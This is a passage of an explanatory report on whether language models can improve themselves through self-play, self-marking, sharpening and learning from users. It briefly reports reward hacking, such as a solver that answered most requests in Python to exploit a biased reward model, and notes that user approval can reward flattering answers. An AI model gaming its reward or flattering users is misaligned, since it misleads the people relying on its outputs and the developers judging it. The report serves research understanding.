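To find out what keeps self-play stable, Pu and colleagues varied the filter and the rewards separately, training a 4-billion-parameter model in seven ways. In some runs, the solver was rewarded for matching the interpreter's answer. In others, its reward was the share of its sixteen attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

They ran the experiment on Python programs and again on programs in a tiny language with fifteen operations, where every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows how often the models predicted the output correctly.

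| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True answers | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter off, the two rewards failed for different reasons. Suppose the correct answer is 9, but twelve of the sixteen attempts give 7 and four give 9. Under the agreement reward, each wrong attempt receives 12/16, or 0.75, and each correct one receives 4/16, or 0.25. The update makes the wrong answer more common, which raises its reward in the next round. On Python, the solver's answers became almost unanimous and almost always wrong within about 200 steps. This is faster than the gradual loss of variety when models train on their own text, because the reward pushes the model towards the error.

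A reward for true answers avoids that trap but can't help when a problem has no true answer. Without the filter, the pool filled with Python programs whose output changes from run to run, such as ones that print the members of a set in arbitrary order, so the solver earned rewards at random. The tiny language has no such programs, and models trained on true answers in it stayed close to their original level.

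Pu and colleagues say that no reward can prevent the collapse without the filter. Their results limit this claim to Python, where the filter has something to remove. They also describe the collapse as irreversible, but none of the runs they report turns the filter back on after a collapse, so nobody knows whether a model could recover.

With the filter on, a solver that never learned a true answer improved from 14% to 67%, only four points behind one that did. In one of these runs, the interpreter only rejected bad programs and didn't influence either role's reward. An outside check on the problems can apparently produce most of the improvement that an outside check on the answers would. This probably requires a model whose most common answer is already often right.

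The filter can be imperfect, but only up to a point. When it let through each faulty program with 20% probability, accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%. At 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Yet the average over a mixture of tests was still 33%, slightly above its starting point of 31%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the failure.

### When no program can check the answer

For most questions, an interpreter can't check whether the problem is good or the answer is right. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can learn by marking its own answers. They supplied the problems, so their experiment isolates the effect of the marking. The problems were logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model had to work out who was who from their statements.

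In the simplest method, the model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. It was then trained to favour the solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged wrong. In a more elaborate method, the model revised its solutions in response to its own feedback. Qi and colleagues compared both methods with training that used the true solutions to determine which answers to favour. The models practised on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight.

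| Size of Gemma 3 model | Before training | Best self-marking method | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Self-marking gave the smallest model 13% of the improvement that true solutions did, the middle model 72% and the largest 87%. Larger models seem to judge their own work better. But the largest model could already solve 78% of the two- and three-person puzzles, which left little room for even true solutions to improve it. The narrow gap between the two methods at that size is therefore weaker evidence for self-marking than it looks.

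Qi and colleagues also tried self-marking on 20,000 mixed prompts, including proofs and science questions that no simple program could mark. The gains were much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one maths benchmark and didn't improve on another. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from plausible but faulty ones, though they couldn't test this without reliable answers.

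A proposer can get reliable answers outside maths and code by basing its questions on documents. In SPICE, a method from 2025, the proposer takes a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. The document serves as an answer key and also supplies facts that the model may not know, so the loop isn't limited to what the model already contains. People wrote the documents, so SPICE still depends on stored human input, although it uses that input in a new way.

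No document contains the answer to a request such as "help me write a difficult email." In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters wrote its own requests and answered them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, against 40.9% for a model trained on Alpaca, a public collection of requests. Two identical models would each win a third of the comparisons and tie the remaining third. An OpenAI model had written most of Alpaca, so the result is only indirect evidence about how self-written requests compare with human ones.

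Their system was also vulnerable to biases in the reward model that judged its responses. In some runs, a particular reward model gave higher scores to computer code, and the solver began to answer most requests in Python. Kuba and colleagues prevented this by adding a second score, for which the original model checked each exchange against seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the response useful.

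A fixed judge's scores also become uninformative once the solver's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart. G-Zero, a method from 2026, uses no judge. Its proposer writes a hint with each question, and training uses the hints to produce pairs of better and worse answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it alongside the proposer and the solver.

J-Zero trains a judge without human comparisons by using two kinds of answer pairs in which one answer is probably better. The first kind pairs the solver's answer with the proposer's. J-Zero assumes that the solver's is better because only the solver has been trained to answer questions. For the second kind, the proposer divides a question into smaller parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. J-Zero assumes that this combined answer is better than one the solver writes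 in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. The solver beat the proposer in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later, when the questions had become harder for both. The combined answers won only 21% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. They won more than half from the fourth round on and eventually about 70% to 80%, making the second method more reliable than the first later in training.

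On benchmarks with checkable answers, a J-Zero model with 4 billion parameters improved from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero and 47.4 for G-Zero. On open-ended requests, it rose from 9.6 to 20.8, while R-Zero reached 12.7 and G-Zero 10.9. Other models judged the open-ended responses, so these scores may partly reflect a style that models rate highly.

J-Zero still draws on outside judgment, however, because its judge began as a public reward model that other developers had trained on preference data. When Chu and colleagues kept this judge fixed, the model still reached 52.7 on checkable benchmarks, with about 82% of the full improvement, and 16.4 on open-ended requests, with about 60%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without training the judge during self-play, though that training helped, especially on open-ended requests.

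### More rounds, other tasks and larger models

Gains from self-generated training often fade quickly. In the logic puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round of self-marking, then to 43.3% and 44.1% in the next two. When Qi and colleagues used true solutions in the third round instead, it reached 52.6%. The model could still have learned much more from the puzzles, but its own marking was no longer good enough. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on selected answers of its own to maths problems. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, and further rounds improved it little or made it worse.

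A model that sets its own problems can run out of usable ones, as well as reliable marks. With the filter fully on, the Python model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool. Loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside from time to time.

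J-Zero is the main exception. It was still improving when training ended after ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same tests. But each round trains the solver for only 15 steps, or 150 in total, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so this is weak evidence that such a loop could continue for very long.

Some of what the models learn carries over to other tasks. Absolute Zero practised only on code and improved at maths. In the stable runs by Pu and colleagues, practice at predicting outputs alone also improved performance at predicting inputs and writing code. J-Zero raised a score on a varied set of reasoning problems from 50.9 to 70.9. By contrast, after self-marking on the mixed collection of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 31.0% to 33.2% on the logic puzzles. Explorer-Zero tests models in the same worlds it trains them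 in, so its results can't show whether learning to use one set of apps makes a model better at using another.

Self-play can also produce much weaker skills than ordinary training. Qi and colleagues tested a published Absolute Zero model with 7 billion parameters on hard maths problems. It solved 32.8%, while a standard instruction-following model of the same size solved 49.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Absolute Zero model started from a base model and the standard one had received its developers' full later training. But it does show that the self-play run didn't make up for the lack of that training.

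Self-play may teach new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. To test this, Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero models and their base models many attempts at the same coding and maths problems, as Yue and colleagues had done for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems supplied by people. The self-play models did better with a few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Self-play therefore seems to preserve a model's range of solutions somewhat better than training on a fixed set of problems, but Chae and colleagues found no sign that it extended that range. They tested only small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

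None of these experiments trained a frontier language model. The largest model had 30 billion parameters and used only about 3 billion for each token. The results show no clear trend with model size. Larger models marked their own logic puzzles more accurately, but J-Zero raised scores on checkable benchmarks by 9.5 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 7.9 for one with 8 billion. Frontier developers publish little about their training and may use self-play more successfully than these studies suggest, though they still buy human-made environments.

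## Whether a closed loop can produce new knowledge

In most of these experiments, models that wrote and graded their own training problems stopped improving after a few rounds. The cause might be small models and imperfect methods, or a limit that no self-contained system can pass. A theorem from information theory does put some knowledge out of such a system's reach, but AlphaZero's success at chess shows that the theorem doesn't rule out self-teaching altogether.

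### What processing data can't add

The theorem is the **data processing inequality**. It concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the data someone has collected about a fact W, and Y is anything computed from X alone, then

*information in Y about W ≤ information in X about W*

Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working, or one bit of uncertainty. A trial that gives the right verdict 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about whether it works. However many reports a model writes from that trial alone, someone who reads them all will get at most 0.53 bits about the drug. A second, independent trial of the same quality would raise the limit to 0.74 bits. If the model has also read about similar drugs, that information raises the limit too.

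The limit no longer applies once something else influences Y, such as another trial or a verifier with knowledge the model lacks. It also matters little for questions that known rules already settle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show that the standard theory gives an odd result for such questions. The inequality comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which only uncertain things carry information. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so in Shannon's sense there is nothing to learn.

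The other standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short program containing the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method can produce the trained network, so by this measure the network contains hardly more information than the rules. Yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. Both measures ignore how much computation is needed. Someone who could do unlimited calculations instantly would find the rules of chess as useful as a perfect chess player, but real learners have to do the calculation.

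### Information for a learner with limited computing

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this cost into account. Imagine every program that can predict some data within a fixed computing budget. A longer program may predict better, which leaves fewer bits to record separately, so we look for the program with the smallest total:

*total = length of the program + bits still needed to record the data with its help*

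The length of the winning program is the data's **epiplexity**, the amount of structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The remaining bits look random to that learner. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that gives heads and tails equal odds. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little epiplexity and few random-looking bits. Working computer code has much more structure, so a longer program saves more bits than it adds. Finzi and colleagues can estimate epiplexity roughly from a training run by adding up how far the prediction error was above its final level at each step. If the error keeps falling for a long time, the model has learned a lot from the data.

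They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They compared three rules that are equally short to write down:

| Rule | What it produces | What happened in training |
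|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular, repeating patterns | The model soon predicted them and had little left to learn |
| 30 | Patterns that look random | The model made no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable patterns | The model kept improving as it used more computing |

Generating the data took the same amount of computing for each rule, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure that isn't obvious from a short rule, though it often creates only noise or repetition.

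Even rearranging existing data can help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of recorded chess games, with either the moves or the final position first, so both versions contained the same facts. Given enough computing, the models that saw the final position first made more prediction errors but learned more structure, probably because predicting the moves required inferring how the position could have arisen. This fits the earlier finding that rephrased web pages can be better training material than the originals without adding any facts.

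Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, but Finzi and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A system could generate patterns from rule 54 and become very good at predicting them without benefiting medicine or even chess. To improve at something people want, it also needs a way to tell which of its experiences are worth learning from.

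### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a system would need to keep improving without any outside input. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a closed system containing a learner, with an observer outside who judges how well the learner performs. The observer's verdict can't enter the system, so the learner has to rely on a substitute inside it, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the learner can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

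- **Feedback:** the substitute gives enough information and stays in line with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the learner's experience is broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the learner has enough capacity and computing power.

He considers feedback and coverage the lasting difficulties, and treats scale as a practical problem that growing computing power may solve.

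Schaul's example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. It contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a learner that earns a point for each one it newly proves. The learner can also invent lemmas (intermediate results) and reuse the ones it proves. As its stock of lemmas grows, it proves more of the collection, and it might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis. The data processing inequality doesn't forbid this, because the axioms already determine what has a proof. But he admits that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, since a proof checker can't drift away from what mathematicians count as a proof.

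Most uses of language have no equivalent of the proof checker. Schaul finds every common source of feedback inadequate for a closed system. Next-token prediction rewards imitating existing text, which is only loosely related to what users want and gives no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences show what people want, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences can be used in a closed system, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking, especially once the learner's answers no longer resemble those people compared. Reinforcement learning needs accurate feedback to correct the learner's behaviour, and it can't fix feedback that is wrong.

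Recent judging models still have this weakness. Yu and colleagues tested nine of them on 150 comparisons designed to expose a preference for long answers, elaborate formatting or a confident tone. Without a rubric, the models averaged between 36% and 54% correct. Most did no better than guessing, and some did worse. With a rubric, they averaged between 64% and 84%. A good rubric can make a model a much better judge, but someone or something must supply one for each new kind of task.

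Coverage is difficult because a self-taught learner's own behavior determines its experience, which can narrow from round to round, as in model collapse. Accurate feedback doesn't prevent this, because even a judge that always ranks the best strategy first can't help if the learner never tries that strategy.

Schaul proposes having the learner play many "language games", a term he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each game, such as a negotiation or a debate, is a set of rules for an exchange in words, with a score at the end. A reliable score is much easier to design for one narrow game than for everything people do with language, and playing many different games would broaden the learner's experience. Something would still have to decide which games are worth playing, but it could judge each game by its effects after the learner had played it for a while.

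The learner might eventually invent its own games. Schaul acknowledges that this process of invention has no well-defined feedback of its own, and that nobody knows whether a measure such as learning progress could keep it on course. His optimism therefore depends on a way to judge games that nobody has developed yet.

### Checking as a source of improvement

A model can sometimes give itself useful feedback because it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and, when judging them, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers are right (27 out of 41). Training on those answers can bring the model's accuracy close to 66%.

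A judge raises the share of right answers only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 30% of the answers are right to begin with, a judge that accepts half of each kind leaves that share unchanged, and one that accepts 40% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones lowers it to 22%.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from this kind of filtering the **generation-verification gap**:

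*gap = average quality of the answers after filtering − average quality before*

In the example, the gap is 36 percentage points. Measuring it separately from training matters because training can raise scores for other reasons. Training improved some of Song and colleagues' models by more than the gap because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

The experiments measured the gap for several families of models, usually with 128 answers to each question. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own maths answers. With the more reliable judging methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. Larger models were also better at judging another model's answers, but answers from stronger models were harder to judge because their mistakes were less obvious.

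A model may be unable to check its own answers even when checking is much easier than solving, as it is in Sudoku. On 4 × 4 puzzles, only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, could improve by checking their own work. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers raised that to about 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data contained many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku.

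Even where filtering works, it soon stops improving the model. On school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at similar speeds for models of different sizes. The earlier example suggests why. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the model learns to write only answers the judge accepts, the judge will accept everything in the next round. A third of the answers in the example would still be wrong, but the judge could no longer identify any of them. The models' answers also became less varied, so their chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts fell. These models were from 2024, and stronger judges may sustain more rounds, but filtering with a fixed judge will eventually stop producing improvement.

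The surveys support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement rely on the strongest feedback. They also describe a study of literary translation in which models' revisions of their own drafts mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original meaning. A model can tell from the draft alone whether a sentence reads well, but to judge whether the meaning is right, it has to understand the original better than it did when it wrote the draft.

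### Recognising facts

Self-judging helps less on factual questions. When Song and colleagues tested models on trivia, one with 72 billion parameters answered about 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering changed every model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. They reasoned that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, and that it needs the same fact to check its answer.

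Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can recognise some correct answers they struggle to produce, so a model can judge answers using knowledge it has trouble recalling. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded statements of each one. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

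The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Davidson and colleagues showed models a possible answer and asked whether it was right, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. If a model can recognise the name of a cure but never produces it, filtering its own answers can't help.

Davidson and colleagues also trained each model on statements that gave new answers to some factual questions. The models began to give the new answers, but when asked to check, they confirmed both the old and new ones. A model that relied on these checks could keep training on outdated facts, and generating more text of its own wouldn't show which answer was current.

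Models need enough data both to produce a correct answer and to recognise one. Davidson and colleagues asked leading models about past stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For poorly documented events, the models could do neither. With more coverage they could recognise the answer, and with still more they could also produce it, though for lottery numbers they never became fully reliable at both. A winning number from 2005 doesn't follow from any rule, so a model can't work it out through longer reasoning if the number wasn't in its data.

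### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve using only its own probabilities. They accept that self-training can't create information that isn't already in the model, but it can make "hidden knowledge" easier to use by moving the model towards the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. They call this **sharpening**.

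A model can fail to give its own most probable answer. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. If we pick the most likely token at every step, we start with A and get a 20% answer. If we instead sample many complete answers and keep the most probable one, we will almost certainly get the 36% answer. Training the model on answers chosen this way teaches it to give them directly.

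Calculating the probability of any given answer is easy, but finding the most probable long answer can require an impractical amount of searching. Huang and colleagues tested six tasks and seven models, sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. For some combinations of model and task, they then trained the model on the chosen answers, and it kept much of the benefit.

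Sharpening works only if the model sometimes produces the good answer, so it has the same coverage problem as reinforcement learning on hard problems. Its success depends on how likely the model already was to give that answer. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of plain sampling and fine-tuning can entirely avoid this dependence in general. They also prove that reinforcement learning can reduce it by deliberately exploring answers the model would rarely give.

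These proofs concern the model's most confident answers, which may be wrong. If a model is confident in a mistake, sharpening makes the mistake more common, as it did in the self-play runs that rewarded agreement without a filter. Sharpening can improve a model whose more confident answers are more often correct, but the model's probabilities alone can't show whether that is the case.

Small models can struggle to learn from their mistakes even with outside help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then tried again with the hint but without the answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to help less. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the correct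 answer is unlikely to succeed without it. But writing a helpful hint is a different skill from choosing between finished answers, so their result doesn't contradict the gains from sharpening, and they don't claim that it applies to frontier models.

### Copying compared with real training

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) starts by arguing that recursion alone doesn't produce progress. If a new model learns only to reproduce the old model's output, perfect training gives an identical model. Errors in training would make the new model different, but nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement.

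The argument is sound, but it concerns a procedure that developers rarely use on its own. The methods in the previous sections filter answers or reward some more than others, which gives the changes a direction. Zenil and colleagues accept that proof checkers, experiments and measured performance can also provide this direction. In their subtitle, they call self-improvement "not near" without a further ingredient, but they describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. The ingredient is building and testing explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal theories. They accept that a neural network could do this itself, and say that frontier systems such as Fable and Astra already do some of it.

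They also show that self-improvement doesn't require outside data to make up a fixed minimum share of the training mixture. A shrinking share can be enough, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose each new model perfectly learns a mixture of outside data and the previous model's output. If the outside share is one half in the first round, one third in the second, one quarter in the third and so on, the original error shrinks to one half, one third and one quarter of its size. After 99 rounds, only 1% of the error remains, although the outside share has fallen to 1%. But if the shares fall faster, to one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, more than half of the error remains no matter how many rounds follow.

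Their experiments are less relevant to self-improvement. They tested 26 versions of language models against Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to patterns that short programs can produce. If such a predictor gave 10% of its weight to a particular simple method, it could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that method. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median one 36.5. This is evidence against the idea that learning to predict text amounts to ideal reasoning from data. But an imperfect predictor can improve with a good verifier, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

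Schaul thinks a closed system can improve without limit, while Zenil and colleagues think a closed loop can't. Much of this disagreement is about what "closed" means. Schaul puts a proof checker inside his closed system. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed when it has no independent way to tell whether an answer is correct, so Schaul's system is open by their definition. Both would expect a theorem prover with a proof checker to improve and would worry about a model that judges its own essays.

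Few real systems test whether a strictly closed loop can produce new knowledge, because self-improving systems, as Yang and colleagues define them, may still use outside checks. The limits on closed loops therefore don't show that systems with such checks must stall, and aren't refuted when those systems improve.

### What a closed loop can reach

A useful test is whether someone with unlimited time to calculate could answer a question from the rules and data the system already has.

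| Question | Do existing rules and data settle it? | What could stop a closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement have a proof? | Yes, once the axioms are fixed | Too little computing, or never trying the right approach |
| What does a document in the training data report? | Yes | The model learned it too weakly to recall or recognise it |
| Do two published findings together suggest a new treatment? | They can suggest it, but not show that it works | A judge that can't tell a good idea from a plausible one |
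| Does an untested compound bind to this protein? | Only as far as known chemistry predicts | Missing measurements |
| Which of two new products will people prefer? | Only as far as past choices predict | Missing reactions from people |

The first two kinds of question leave much room for progress. Mathematics, algorithms and much of software have many consequences that nobody has worked out yet, and a system that found them would produce knowledge new to everyone. Some of these consequences would still take too much computation to find. For example, rule 30 is as simple as rule 54, but the models in the experiment learned nothing useful about what it eventually produces.

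The treatment question lies in between, and much of science resembles it. A closed loop could find a theory that explains old measurements better than any existing one. But as Zenil and colleagues point out, different mechanisms can fit the same observations. Suppose two theories explain all the existing measurements and predict different results only for an experiment that nobody has done. A model can work out both predictions and identify the experiment that would decide between the theories, but it can't learn the result until a person or machine runs the experiment.

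## Learning from users and from use in the world

A model can act and record what happens, which gives it results it couldn't have calculated. Once it is in **deployment**, meaning that people and firms use it outside its developer's tests, its use produces such results continually. For example, a programmer keeps or deletes a line of code the model suggested, or a customer gives up or asks the same question again. Some researchers want AI systems to learn mainly from events like these, and a few developers already train models on them.

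### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it better than people at the most important ones. They also think the most useful human data will soon run out. In their view, a learner that keeps improving needs data that improve with it, and they expect it to generate those data through its own actions. Their examples include AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

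Most chatbots have short conversations and carry little over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton propose agents that keep learning over months or years. A health assistant connected to someone's watch could track their sleep and exercise and find out in June whether its advice from March had helped. It could also recommend things that bring no benefit at first but help later.

Silver and Sutton also want to change what the reward measures. An expert who marks a cake recipe after only reading it is predicting how good the cake will be, which they call prejudgement. An agent trained on these marks can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. A **grounded reward** measures what happened afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. Heart rates, exam results, sales and the measured strength of a material can serve as grounded rewards. People's feedback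 can too, provided it reports a consequence.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could select and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter, and the network begins by rewarding the agent for the number of steps recorded by the user's watch. A month later the user is walking 15,000 steps a day, sleeping badly and complaining of exhaustion. The complaint trains the network to give sleep more weight, and the agent then works towards the new combination of measurements. By this point the system has used thousands of measurements from the watch but only one goal and one complaint from the user.

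Silver and Sutton therefore argue that AI should not learn mainly from human data, but they keep people as a source of goals. They expect a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of independent learning.

In August 2026 Sutton extended the argument to synthetic data, which he called "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He appeared with Khurram Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. They base their objection on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains so many other agents. A program that generates data can describe only a much smaller world. Sutton gave the example of his interviewers' thoughts, which mattered to him but which no program could generate.

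Javed added that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. A drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, could learn from its own flights, but to learn from synthetic data it would need an expert who had already worked out how to fly that way.

The experiments with synthetic data support only part of this. Rephrased web pages improve models, and Explorer-Zero learned to operate simulated apps by practising tasks that no person had written. But people had written the original pages and built the apps, and Sutton and Javed argue that this human work limits what a model can learn. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix…* (2026) notes that the objection is weakest in maths and code, where answers can be checked, and that Sutton's specific complaints are about human minds and the physical world.

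Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this Europe's largest seed round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe a system that learns without pre-training or imitation "in a world built to teach it". This is more radical than the hope in the 2025 paper of combining learning from experience with the breadth that models have gained from human text. Javed's question about synthetic data also applies, since someone presumably has to build that world and decide what it should teach.

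### Objections to learning mainly from experience

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, doubts that human data and experience are rivals. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he argues that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. He compares models trained on human text to fossil fuels, which were a necessary intermediate stage.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits his view, because it had early successes to build on only because its base model had been trained on so much maths. AlphaZero could start from random moves because its opponent was equally bad, so one of them would sometimes win. A model that started by writing programs out of random characters would have no successes to learn from, because such programs practically never pass a test.

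Sutton and Javed accept some of this. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should support each other, and Javed didn't object to any amount of training on text before release. They complain that the model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. A chatbot may keep notes about a user, but it doesn't learn from them the way it learned from its training data.

The obstacle is **catastrophic forgetting**, in which training on something new damages what a model already knew. Sutton believes it can be cured. He would give every parameter its own rate of change, so that most barely change when the model learns one new thing, and keep adding new units with random settings. But he says his company hopes to achieve the full combination in the next couple of years. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an account of a lecture he gave in Singapore, reports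 that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades.

Gaining experience in the physical world also takes time and money, and some mistakes are too damaging to risk. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel where the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad imagined an AI learning by trial and error to control the magnets that guide protons around CERN's collider. A single error could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, as they are in Go. Silver agreed that people should use it where a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid large ones. In their paper, he and Sutton add that slow experiments such as drug trials may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

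Many tasks also lack a clear measure of success. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* calls this perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning, since models trained to reason have become much better at maths but not necessarily at creative work. Users' reactions are one possible measure, and developers can collect them cheaply.

### How use becomes training data

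Developers pay contractors to compare answers, whereas users react to answers for their own reasons and software records what they do. Each kind of reaction is evidence of an answer's quality, but it may have another cause.

| What the user does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up | The answer was good | The answer was flattering, or wrong in a way the user couldn't see |
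| Accepts a suggested line of code | The line was useful | The line was short and obvious |
| Leaves the code in place | The code works | Nobody has looked at it since |
| Rephrases the request or complains | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
| Ends the conversation | The task is finished | The user gave up |

The choice of clue affects what the model learns. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot, its programming assistant, for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For a later model, GitHub also counted how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. That number rose by 20%, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

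Conversations contain richer clues, because users often explain what went wrong. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), people gave a model instructions for solving abstract puzzles. When the model misunderstood, they tended to rephrase the instruction or show frustration, and the model learned to recognise these signs in its past conversations. Training on this feedback raised the share of completed tasks from 31% to 82% over thousands of interactions, without paid annotators.

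Ordinary chats are harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two public collections of chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat. Using the content of users' complaints improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of the feedback depended largely on the quality of the user's first request. In the puzzle experiment, every user had the same clear task, which probably made complaints much easier to interpret.

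### Cursor's training on live users

The code editor Cursor is one of the best-documented commercial examples of learning from users. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor therefore has a huge record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

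A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, then

*expected reward for showing the suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25*

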